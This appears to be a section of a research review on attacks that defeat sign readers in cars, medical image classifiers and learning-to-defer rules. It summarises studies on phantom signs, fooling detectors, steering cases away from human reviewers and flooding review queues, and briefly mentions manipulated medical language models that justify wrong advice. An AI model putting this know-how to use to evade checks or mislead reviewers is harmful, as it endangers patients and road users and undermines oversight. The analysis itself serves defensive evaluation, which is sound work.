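### Altered signs on production cars

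Researchers began to doubt attacks on real signs soon after the first ones appeared. In 2017 researchers used black and white stickers to make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), another group soon showed that standard object detectors withstood these attacks. The same group later fooled a detector, but only with large, visible changes to the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then extended the DARTS method to speed-limit signs and reported that the altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

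The broadest test of production cars gave a much less alarming result. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four car models from leading brands. It used three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, which makes them closest to false-rejection attacks. The attacker had no access to the cars' software and designed the stickers using public sign-recognition models.

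Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in every run, both against the stop-sign reader of one car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to other models.

But the conditions favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed a car has more than 20 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Also, with only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

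Object tracking, which follows objects over time, also makes it harder to hide a sign. It can keep a detection for up to about three seconds, so a sign that the camera misses in some frames does not disappear immediately. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluated three sign-hiding attacks with tracking, planning and control included. It found that limitations in the attacks' design made it harder for them to affect the whole system, and proposed a new attack that takes the rest of the system into account.

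### How memory helps a false sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory for much longer than tracking does. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove past. Those three cars still displayed the sign, and cleared a stop sign only after passing its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to prevent detection during the entire approach, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once, perhaps for less than a second.

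Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works on each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are:

- Hiding a real sign: xᵐ.
- Creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

Suppose each attack has a probability x = 0.5 of working on any one stretch of road, and the car passes through m = 5 independent stretches. Hiding a sign succeeds only 3% of the time because it has to work on all five, while a false sign succeeds 97% of the time because it has to work on just one. Real stretches aren't independent, since a poster that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 15, so the real gap should be smaller.

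When Wang and colleagues applied this model to measurements of one published method, the hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and the false-sign attack 64.2%, on average across six models the attacker had no access to. The hiding attack had seemed better when they averaged over frames. They did not test false signs on the cars, so their finding that 28 of 30 combinations failed is weak evidence about OOD attacks.

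Memory also complicates the original misclassification attack. If a car reads an altered sign correctly from far away but misreads it up close, the result depends on whether the later reading replaces the stored one. Wang and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Posters that production cars accept

Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Wang and colleagues' study, tested false signs on two production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator. The attacker describes a picture, such as a red octagon with a ghost on it, and DiffSign adjusts the generator's starting point until a public sign detector classifies the picture as a stop sign. The results look like logos or graffiti, and the attacker prints them as posters 60 cm wide.

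One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign after passing the posters. The overall success rate was 97% across set-ups that included posters in front of the car and off to the side, with ten runs each. This is the strongest evidence that OOD attacks can fool production cars, but the test covered only what appeared on the dashboard or central display, so it doesn't show that either car would have braked.

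In simulated braking tests by Ma and colleagues, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs. It never stopped for posters made with earlier methods, because the camera recognised those only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection is therefore enough only if the car still has time to respond.

Some DiffSign images don't clearly deserve rejection. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so a poster might attract attention even from people who don't take it for a sign. The detector and the participants relied on different features. When Ma and colleagues left the word "STOP" out of the description, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector accepted 82% of the images. When they removed the shape,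 colour, text and pattern of a stop sign all at once, 16% of people still recognised one and the detector accepted 54% of the images.

Defences that look for suspicious patches did not solve the problem. The most effective of the three tested reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the sign reader then detected only 4% of genuine signs. The least disruptive kept 97% of genuine signs detectable, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. A car with the first defence would miss nearly every stop sign, which is the failure an attacker with stickers is trying to cause.

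### Projected phantoms

An attacker can also show the car a picture of a real sign or a real person. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, call such images phantoms. They added a stop sign to an advert on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla braked for it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a Wired article about the research, gives a longer minimum display time for the Tesla, 0.42 seconds. Many drivers would miss or ignore an image that brief.

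Phantoms are better evidence about the consequences of an attack than about confidence scores. A classifier that labels a picture of a stop sign "stop" is right about the picture, and because the picture resembles the training data, an OOD detector that examines only the picture has no basis for rejecting it. The car's mistake is to treat a picture on a billboard as a sign that applies to the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane markings in front of a moving car, and similarly says that such attacks exploit a model's intended function rather than its vulnerabilities.

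These attacks need little expertise. *MobilBye* (2019) proposed carrying the projector on a drone, and Nassi and colleagues estimated that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. No evidence remains at the scene once the attacker switches off the projector. In January 2020, an early version of the phantom study by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had yet encountered such attacks outside research.

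Newer tests don't always leave the car time to react. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted pictures that look like solid objects from one viewpoint, and reports a 100% success rate in simulated sunny and cloudy conditions. But the illusion takes effect when the car is 7 to 8 metres away. At 50 mph, the top speed tested, the car covers that distance in about a third of a second, so it could slow very little before reaching the picture. It could still brake suddenly with traffic behind it.

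### What maps and other sensors can correct

A map that lists every road sign would help against both attacks. A car could stop at a mapped stop sign that it failed to recognise, and treat a stop sign that the map did not show as possibly fake. But roadworks and accidents require temporary signs, so a car that ignored every unmapped sign would also be unsafe.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the four cars they tested did not need to match a sign to a map before displaying it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign placed on the roof of a car park, where no map would show signs. They also looked up the sign readers of 13 brands, and for 12 of those brands the manuals and websites mention only a camera as the source of sign information.

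Other sensors are more useful against false obstacles than false signs. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would show empty space where a projected pedestrian seems to stand. Lidar can't read a sign, and Pavlitska and colleagues point out that other sensors therefore can't correct a misread one. A logo on a poster is even harder to catch with lidar, which would detect a flat board by the roadside, much as it would for a real sign.

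A second sensor does not help if the car acts on the camera alone. The Teslas in the phantom study braked for a projected pedestrian even though their radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected it. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the cars follow a "better safe than sorry" policy. This makes sense for obstacles because ignoring a real pedestrian is far worse than braking for a false one. For the same reason, a car can't discard an uncertain obstacle and drive on, as Sitawarin and colleagues' system does with an uncertain sign.

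Nassi and colleagues propose a defence that uses four small networks to check an object's reflected light, surroundings, surface and depth. In their tests, it had a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. It would probably be less effective against a printed logo, whose light, surface and depth resemble those of a real sign, so only the surroundings would help distinguish the two.

Attackers can also exploit the way a car combines its sensors. One common design accepts an object when the camera and lidar place it in roughly the same position, so an attacker who fools both sensors in matching ways can make the system accept an object that isn't there. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, simulated such an attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals. They also reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car sensors and found that few examined systems that combine sensors, and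 that real-world testing was limited.

### A test on a deployed car

The missing experiment would compare both attacks on the same car, with its usual maps, sensors and software, on a closed road at normal speeds. It should record the car's braking and speed as well as what its display shows. For a driverless car, it should also record any request for remote assistance, because an attack can stop the car by making it ask for help.

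Each run would use one of five objects: a genuine stop sign, a stop sign altered to read as something else, an unmodified logo, the same logo after an attack, and a printed copy of a genuine stop sign. The unmodified logo would show how often the car mistakes a logo for a sign without an attack. The printed copy is there because the car might ignore any stop sign where its map shows none. If it ignored the copy, its failure to stop for the attacked logo would not be evidence that its sign reader resists attack. Before the test, a panel of people should confirm that they don't mistake the logo for a sign.

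The manufacturer would have to give the attackers access to the full system, since stickers designed on a public model may fail only because the car uses a different model. A second round without access would show what an outsider could do. Each attack would also need far more than three runs. If the car resisted 59 runs in a row, the testers could be 95% confident that the attack's success rate under those conditions was below 5%.

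Manufacturers could answer part of the question from their own records by counting how often their cars brake for signs that don't exist and checking what the camera recorded each time. If some ordinary adverts and logos already cause this braking, an attacker could put up copies of them.

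## How realistic are the attacks in medical diagnosis?

A diagnostic system can usually leave a difficult image to a doctor, whereas a car has to act on a sign within seconds. Rejecting an input is therefore much less disruptive in medicine than on the road. The more a system relies on rejection, the more harm an attack that prevents it can do.

### Two attacks on a mole classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell benign moles from melanomas. Suppose a clinic uses a similar network, accepts its label when the confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise sends the patient to a dermatologist.

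In a misclassification attack, the attacker changes a photograph of a melanoma until the network labels it "benign". In an OOD attack, the attacker starts with an image that cannot correctly be labelled either a benign mole or a melanoma. It might show a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is not a type of mole, or be too blurred for anyone to judge. For a chest X-ray model, it might be an X-ray of a hand.

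If the network labels the carcinoma "benign" with a confidence of 0.6, the clinic refers the patient to a dermatologist, who will probably recognise the cancer. If an attacker raises the confidence to 0.95, the clinic sends the patient home without a doctor looking at the image. An attack on the melanoma can also keep a patient from seeing a doctor, but the network classified the melanoma correctly before the attack, so a second network or a new photograph may recover the right label. Neither of the network's labels is right for the carcinoma, so referral was the only correct response.

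The referral rule does not protect the melanoma patient well either. Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02. They attacked each one directly, and also through a substitute with the same architecture that they had trained separately. The table gives accuracy, with average confidence in brackets:

| Images | Unaltered | Attacked directly | Attacked through a substitute |
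|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 91.0% (90.4%) | 0% (100%) | 0.01% (90.9%) |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% (96.1%) | 0% (100%) | 15.1% (92.6%) |
| Moles | 87.6% (94.1%) | 0% (100%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |

A confidence threshold would stop almost none of the direct attacks, because the networks were more confident in the attacked images than in the originals. Substitute networks are also fairly easy to build in medicine, since most published systems adapt one of a few standard networks. Ordinary medical classifiers remain just as fragile. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), their accuracy under attack was at most 0.04%, while adversarially trained classifiers scored between 57% and 74%.

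### Failures without an attacker

Medical models receive unfamiliar images even without an attacker, because hospitals change scanners and patients turn up with rare diseases. The same 2026 paper tested classifiers on images of familiar conditions from new sources. Average accuracy across the classes was 24.9% for tissue slides and 27.7% for retinal scans, where guessing among the four classes would score 25%. These images are in-distribution by the definition used here because they still have a correct label. The figures don't measure how often a model would refer such images to a doctor, which depends on its confidence.

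Adversarial training raised the two figures to 45.8% and 60.9%. But on CIFAR-10 it had made detectors worse at rejecting unmodified OOD images. A hospital that adopted it might therefore get better results from a new scanner but miss more unfamiliar diseases, so the hospital would have to measure both.

Mirzaei and Mathis tested a case closer to an unfamiliar disease. They took brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's research project, and randomly chose 60% of the classes to treat as known and the rest as unknown. Without an attack, nine detectors had AUROCs between 64.0% and 86.9%. Given pairs of one known and one unknown scan, even the best detector would rank the unknown scan as more familiar in about 13 of every 100. AUROC does not give the miss rate at a clinic's threshold, but errors can be frequent at this AUROC, as they were for AROS on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

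The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists work on skin cancer, on rare conditions missing from the training data, and on "silent failures" in scans of lungs with Covid-19, where a model makes errors without warning. An attacker might only need to find such images rather than create them.

### Tests on attacked medical images

Much of the medical research on detecting attacks tests whether a system can spot an altered version of a familiar image. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that attacks on medical images were easier to create than attacks on everyday photographs but also easier to detect. Simple detectors reached an AUROC above 98%, because the attacks tended to change large areas outside the diseased region. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system,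 classification or detection?* (2020) is more cautious, because some attacked images lie so close to clean ones that a detector will miss them and the classifier has to label them correctly.

The newest of these detectors, from *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), disturbs each image and checks how much the network's prediction changes. The paper reports unusually high detection rates and failed attempts to design an attack against the detector. That is weak evidence of security, since Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors whose designers had also believed they worked.

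Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to testing an OOD attack. They used the Mahalanobis score to protect a classifier that detects malaria parasites in blood cells. The score detected nearly all images attacked with the fast gradient sign method but missed about 24% of those attacked with DeepFool. They also tested the score on OOD images but did not attack them. Those images came from another malaria dataset, so each one presumably still had a correct label of "infected" or "healthy".

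Two papers on robust detection did attack unfamiliar medical images. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, used four sets of scans. In each experiment, one class counted as normal and the detector had to reject the others, so a detector trained on healthy brains might have to reject a brain with a tumour. The attacks used a budget of 2/255. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the ADNI scans with a budget of at least 4/255. The table gives the AUROC before and after a PGD attack for the detector that did best on unaltered scans and the one that did best under attack:

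| Scans | Best on unaltered scans | Best under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 98.5% → 1.3% | 87.3% → 68.6% |
| Brain MRI | 99.9% → 1.5% | 76.3% → 68.4% |
| Brain tumours | 97.4% → 6.4% | 89.0% → 67.0% |
| Covid-19 | 91.0% → 9.1% | 79.6% → 58.3% |
| ADNI | 86.9% → 0.1% | 80.9% → 61.7% |

A hospital that picked its detector by performance on unaltered scans would have picked one that an attacker could defeat almost completely. The detectors in the right-hand column (RODEO for the first four rows and AROS for ADNI) performed far better under attack, but a detector with an AUROC of 60% to 70% is still a poor safeguard.

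RODEO's results also suggest that medical detectors need training examples made from medical images. The method uses an image generator to turn real scans into similar images that no longer belong to the normal class. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced these images with everyday photographs from ImageNet, the AUROC for attacked head CT scans fell from 68.6% to 1.3%.

In both papers the attacker altered the known scans as well as the unfamiliar ones, so an attack on only the unfamiliar scans would probably do less damage. Neither set of tests measured how often an unfamiliar scan passed a fixed threshold and was confidently labelled "benign", and neither included scans of the wrong body part or faulty scans. Hossein Mirzaei is the first author of both papers, so independent tests would be valuable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues name medical diagnosis as a reason to study the problem, but their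 main tests use everyday images. Few tests of OOD attacks use medical images, and those that do provide little evidence about any system in clinical use.

### Who would alter an image

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, look for motives in American health insurance, where fraud costs about $250 billion a year. Doctors already adjust what they submit to get past insurers' software. For example, the Endocrine Society recommended that doctors treating patients with obesity bill for the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to deny claims that use the syndrome's code for obesity treatment. The codes submitted are accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to get the claim approved.

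Fraud involving images could develop in the same way. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier says it is malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' melanomas. The insurer could respond by checking that each photograph shows the right patient, which is possible because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. The dermatologist could then alter a photograph of the right patient's benign mole, which would pass the identity check. In a demonstration by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, such a change took a network from over 99% confidence that a mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant.

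Referring uncertain cases to the doctor doesn't help here because the doctor is the attacker, so the insurer would need an independent reviewer. An altered image of a wart might fool the classifier into diagnosing melanoma, but a reviewer would see that it was a wart. Altering an image of a borderline mole is much safer for the fraudster, because specialists often disagree about such cases. An OOD attack is therefore probably a poor choice for billing fraud unless nobody looks at the images.

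Drug trials offer a larger financial incentive. According to a study cited in the 2018 preprint, the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval. If a regulator let software measure tumours in scans, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make the tumours seem smaller. Insurers have the opposite incentive to doctors, and could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery. These are misclassification attacks too, since the images are of the kind the software is designed to process.

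An OOD attack makes more sense when someone wants to harm a patient or hide a diagnosis, and the system would otherwise send the case to a doctor. The attacker needs access to the image after it leaves the scanner and before it reaches the software.

### When the alteration fools the doctor too

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed that such access was possible. With a hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and connected a small device to the CT scanner's network, which let them intercept unencrypted scans. They report that hospitals often do not encrypt this internal traffic, partly because older equipment does not support encryption.

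They also built a tool that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. It cuts out a small block of the scan, uses a GAN to fill in the centre with a tumour or healthy tissue, and pastes the block back. Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones:

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed, radiologists unaware | Misdiagnosed, radiologists warned |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
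| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

An automated screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. Warning radiologists about the tampering helped much less when cancer had been removed from a scan than when it had been added, perhaps because they had nothing suspicious to examine more closely.

Human review therefore works well against some attacks and poorly against others. If an attacker makes small pixel changes to an X-ray of a hand, a radiologist will still see a hand. But the radiologists in this experiment saw convincing pictures of cancer or healthy lungs. An OOD detector would be unlikely to reject such pictures, just as it would be unlikely to reject the stop sign on the digital billboard.

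Later tests can correct some of these errors, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes treat patients based on a scan alone. A false finding can also do harm before anyone corrects it. In one of their scenarios, a political candidate withdraws from an election after a scan appears to show cancer.

Text-based systems may make review even harder. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, and warns that such models can give plausible reasons for wrong advice.

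### Simpler ways to cheat

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, published alongside the *Science* article, Samuel Finlayson (2019) himself wrote that attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and that he worried more about models that fail on new groups of patients. He also thought attacks on medical images were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image software to approve claims.

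Even if insurers adopted such software, a doctor could rotate the camera, or take several photographs and submit the one that scored best. Either is easier to excuse than adding calculated noise. People with access to a hospital's systems could more simply edit the written report or swap two patients' files. Also, people who could cause harm won't necessarily do so. Finlayson notes that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to do it.

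Real-world evidence from that period supports the sceptics. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, wrote that such attacks had yet to make a significant impact outside research. But undetectable attacks would rarely be reported, and insurers and hospitals have since had seven years to automate more decisions.

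Controlled systems can also block many attacks. The scanner could compute a digital fingerprint, called a hash, when it takes an image, and the diagnostic software could check that the hash still matches. This would detect any later change to the pixels, whether the attacker started with an image of a melanoma or an X-ray of a hand. It would not catch a doctor who chose a favourable camera angle, because that happens before the image is recorded. The 2018 preprint describes a stronger version of this attack, in which someone fixes a printed patch to the lens. In digital tests, such patches cut the accuracy of all three classifiers to below 1%. A hash also wouldn't help when the model accepts an unaltered image of an unfamiliar disease.

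### CoDoC and its single input

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or defer to clinicians. CoDoC's only input is the model's confidence score. From past cases with known outcomes, it estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers wherever the clinicians did better. It smooths these estimates because hospitals often have few positive cases, and one American dataset had only 26 cancers for tuning.

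The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers examine each one and may call in a third. When CoDoC deferred to this process, the results were:

| | Usual double reading | CoDoC with double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Human readings per case | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, although the rounded figures here imply about 20%. The reduction in work is larger. Each deferred case needs at least two readings, so CoDoC can have sent no more than 35% of the mammograms to human readers.

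In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a more flexible rule on the test data itself, and it still barely improved on the model alone. Those two systems' confidence scores did not contain enough information to show when a radiologist would do better.

The same limitation matters for security. Suppose CoDoC defers mammograms that score between 0.2 and 0.7, where a higher score means that cancer is more likely. A faulty scan that scores 0.4 goes to a radiologist. If an attacker lowers its score to 0.1, CoDoC treats it like a scan of a healthy breast with the same score, and nobody reads it. An attacker could hide a cancer that scored 0.4 in the same way. The patients most at risk are those whose scans CoDoC would otherwise have sent to a radiologist.

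Dvijotham and colleagues stress-tested CoDoC across different image types, hospitals, readers, workflows, and diagnostic software. These were natural variations, not attacks, and all the images belonged to the screening task. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting hypothetical because the researchers applied CoDoC to historical cases.

But parts of this design were already in use when Dvijotham and colleagues wrote. Many tuberculosis centres with AI software could send some X-rays to a radiologist, and some countries required a radiologist to be present. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image-reading system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. For systems like these, the danger of an OOD attack depends on how many images they clear without human review and whether anything besides the confidence score can trigger a review.

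### Measuring the risk

A hospital could start by measuring how often its diagnostic system fails without an attacker. It would run the system, at the threshold it uses in practice, on images of diseases outside the system's classes, wrong body parts and faulty scans, and count how many the system accepts with a confident answer. If the system accepted none of 300 such images, the hospital could be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of images of that kind.

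Testers would then attack the same images, aiming for a confident "benign", and attack genuine cancers with the same budget. They should send both sets through the hospital's normal route, because compression or resizing might remove small changes. One team would have an insider's access, and another could only submit images as an outside clinic would. Testers should compare how many patients in each group no longer see a doctor. For patients who still do, radiologists should read the images together with the patient's earlier scans and test results, without knowing which images are altered.

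None of this would show whether anyone is carrying out such attacks. Insurers and hospitals could find out by storing a hash of each image when the scanner takes it and comparing it with the hash of the image that reaches the software. They would have to rule out routine changes such as compression, then examine the remaining mismatches by hand. They should also look for doctors who repeatedly submit several photographs of the same mole, because comparing hashes would not detect someone who kept only the most profitable one.

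## Does deferring to people or other models contain the harm?

Diagnostic software and driverless taxis can both pass difficult cases to a person. The safety argument is that even a weak model does little harm if it handles only familiar inputs and passes the rest to people or other models. This assumes that the rule for deferring still works on inputs designed to defeat it. That rule is usually either another trained network or a threshold on a confidence score, and an attacker can run PGD against both.

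The theory of deferral mostly leaves attackers out. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version, in which training minimises a smoother substitute for the loss from the chosen expert's errors and fees. If the substitute is within u of its minimum, the deferral rule's average loss is at most 2√(C₀u) above the best possible, where C₀ is an upper limit on the loss from any choice. With C₀ = 1 and u = 0.0001, that is 0.02. But the average is over the data the system ordinarily receives, where altered logos hardly ever appear, so a rule could meet the guarantee and still mishandle every altered logo.

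Adversarial inputs may cause the system to keep a case it should defer, send a case to an expert who is bad at it, or defer more cases than reviewers can read.

### A queue with room for 600 cases

Suppose a service receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector catches 85% of those and also defers 5% of the other 9,900. Reviewers get 580 cases and have time for 600. An attacker could then change the day in two ways:

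| | OOD inputs deferred | Ordinary inputs deferred | Total | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 85 | 495 | 580 | 0 |
| Attacker alters all 100 OOD inputs and 97.4% pass | About 3 | 495 | About 498 | 0 |
| Attacker gets 200 more ordinary inputs deferred | 85 | 695 | 780 | 180 |

The example is invented, but its 97.4% miss rate comes from the 2019 tests of ODIN on attacked ImageNet pictures. In the second row, the system confidently labels about 97 OOD inputs instead of 15, while the reviewers' workload falls by 14%. To the person managing the queue, the attack looks like an ordinary drop in work.

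An operator who watched for unusually short queues might notice the attack. If the detector's decisions on different inputs were independent, the daily total would typically vary by about 22, so a drop of 82 would stand out. Real traffic varies more, and a patient attacker could alter only 30 of the 100 inputs, which would shorten the queue by about 25. The attacker could also cause 82 ordinary inputs to be deferred, bringing the total back to 580.

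In the third row, the harm depends on what the service does with the 180 unread cases. If reviewers pick cases at random, about 20 of the 85 deferred OOD inputs will go unread. A service that releases unread cases with the model's original label would accept those 20, even though the attacker never altered them. Holding unread cases until someone reads them avoids this, but the backlog grows by 180 cases a day.

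An attacker can flood the queue without altering any inputs. The detector catches 85% of unmodified OOD inputs, so submitting about 235 ordinary logos adds 200 cases to the queue. With a better detector, slightly fewer logos would be enough.

### Steering cases to the wrong expert

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, carried out what they believe is the first study of attacks on a deferral rule. Their system has a model and several experts, all fixed in advance. A separate network, called the rejector, scores the model and each expert for every input, and the highest score decides who answers. The attacker changes the input within a perturbation budget and has one of two goals:

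- In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the rejector choose anyone but the best option, so that the system's overall cost rises.
- In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an expert and raises the rejector's preference for that expert.

An attacker might choose an expert known to be weak, or choose one for financial gain. For example, if a medical system pays specialists per case, a specialist's business partner could steer more cases to that specialist.

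The main test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. They specialised in 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 classes. Each expert was right 94% of the time on those classes and guessed at random on the others. Montreuil and colleagues compared an existing deferral method with their own defence, SARD. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, next to the accuracy that the attacker's chosen target would achieve alone:

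| Attack | Target's accuracy alone | Existing method | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steer to the model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Steer to expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steer to expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steer to expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the existing method, when the attacker steered cases to the model or to either of the first two experts, the system was almost exactly as accurate as that model or expert alone, so the attacker seems to have controlled nearly every choice. The attacker had less control when steering cases to the weak third expert, which received about 89% of the images if the rest kept the usual 72.8% accuracy.

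The untargeted result of 17.2% can't be the worst case, because steering every image to the third expert lowered accuracy to 13.4%. An untargeted attacker could do the same, or lower accuracy further by steering each image to an expert who gets it wrong. Since the untargeted attack didn't find the worst case, SARD's 49.8% may also be too high.

SARD trains the rejector on a loss with two terms. The ordinary term rewards good choices, and the second penalises large shifts that an attacker could cause in the gaps between the rejector's scores, which makes its choices more stable. Montreuil and colleagues prove that SARD is consistent, meaning roughly that a rule that does well on the training loss also comes close to the best possible deferral loss under attack. The proof does not guarantee that a particular image will go to the right expert.

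The defence, SARD, reduces accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points. On these images, the existing method beats the model alone by 11.8 points and SARD beats it by 6, so SARD loses about half the benefit of having experts. Training is also much slower, because SARD ran for 1,500 passes through the data instead of 500 and used a 40-step PGD attack of size 8/255 to estimate the worst change. Under the formula, the model and each expert need a separate attack, which would add 160 gradient computations to every training step.

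The loss of accuracy was smaller on other tasks. On finding objects in photographs, SARD scored 43.9 out of 100 without an attack, and the existing method scored 44.4. An untargeted attack cut SARD's score to 39.0 and the existing method's to 9.7. In a test on Californian house prices, both methods had an error of 0.17 without an attack. An attack that steered cases to an expert trained only on Northern California raised the error to 0.41 with the existing method and 0.18 with SARD.

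These tests attack only the rejector. The model and experts answer as if the image were unaltered, so a system that never deferred would keep its 61.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.2% for the system with experts. But in a real attack, the model would also receive the altered image, and PGD can make an undefended classifier wrong almost every time. A person would hardly notice a change of 8/255, so deferring to a competent person could still produce a correct answer. These tests can't measure that benefit because their simulated experts give fixed answers.

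### Deferring an input that has no right label

All of these attacks start from in-distribution images. The untargeted attack depends on the loss from each expert's answer, which can't be calculated for a logo because a logo has no correct label.

However, the targeted attack could start from a logo. Its formula multiplies the rejector's loss by a cost that stays the same while the attacker changes the image, so removing the cost doesn't affect which change works best. An attacker could therefore take a logo that the rejector would send to a person and change it until the rejector sends it to the model instead. If the model also labels it confidently, this is an OOD attack on the whole system.

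There seem to be no published measurements of how often deferral contains the harm. Lyons Keenan and colleagues come close, since they attack detectors starting from OOD inputs and train them to resist attacks in both directions. But their tests end when the detector accepts or rejects the input. A test of deferral would also have to record who receives the logo and what they do with it.

Deferring an input that should be rejected helps only if the recipient can reject it. A person shown a logo can reply "this is not a road sign" if the review form has that option. A second sign-reading model with the same three classes as the first has no correct output for the logo either, however accurate it is on real signs.

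### Flooding a moderation team

Sehwag and colleagues tested an attack on the content filter of Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. The filter sorts images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of random noise, all labelled "safe" by the filter. Using only the scores the filter returned, they altered all 30 images to get each of the four other labels. This took about 3,000 queries on average, and the filter's mean confidence in the chosen label was 0.7. In one example, with a budget of 16/255, an image went from 96% "safe" to 90% "explicit".

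In a working service, people would have to review such images. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that an attacker could open many fake accounts and upload harmless pictures until moderators had little time for anything else. They compare this with an accidental case in which London's Metropolitan Police were trying to use computer vision to find nudity in photographs, and reportedly had many false alarms because desert scenes are popular as wallpapers.

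The test supports part of this scenario by showing that an outsider can create false alarms in a commercial filter, but nobody uploaded the images to a platform or measured the effect on a review queue. At 3,000 queries each, 200 different images would take 600,000 queries, which a service might notice. An attacker could save queries by uploading slightly different copies of one successful image, but moderators could then group the copies and judge them together.

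The attack is also hard to classify as an OOD attack. Digits and clothes come from a different source than the filter's training data, but "safe" is arguably their correct label, so changing it to "explicit" would be a misclassification attack by the definition used here. Either kind of attack increases the moderators' workload, so an operator can't prevent flooding just by defending against false rejections.

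An attacker could realistically use large numbers of fake accounts. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic accused three competitors of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to copy the model's abilities. The same kind of access could be used to fill a review queue.

### The San Francisco power cut

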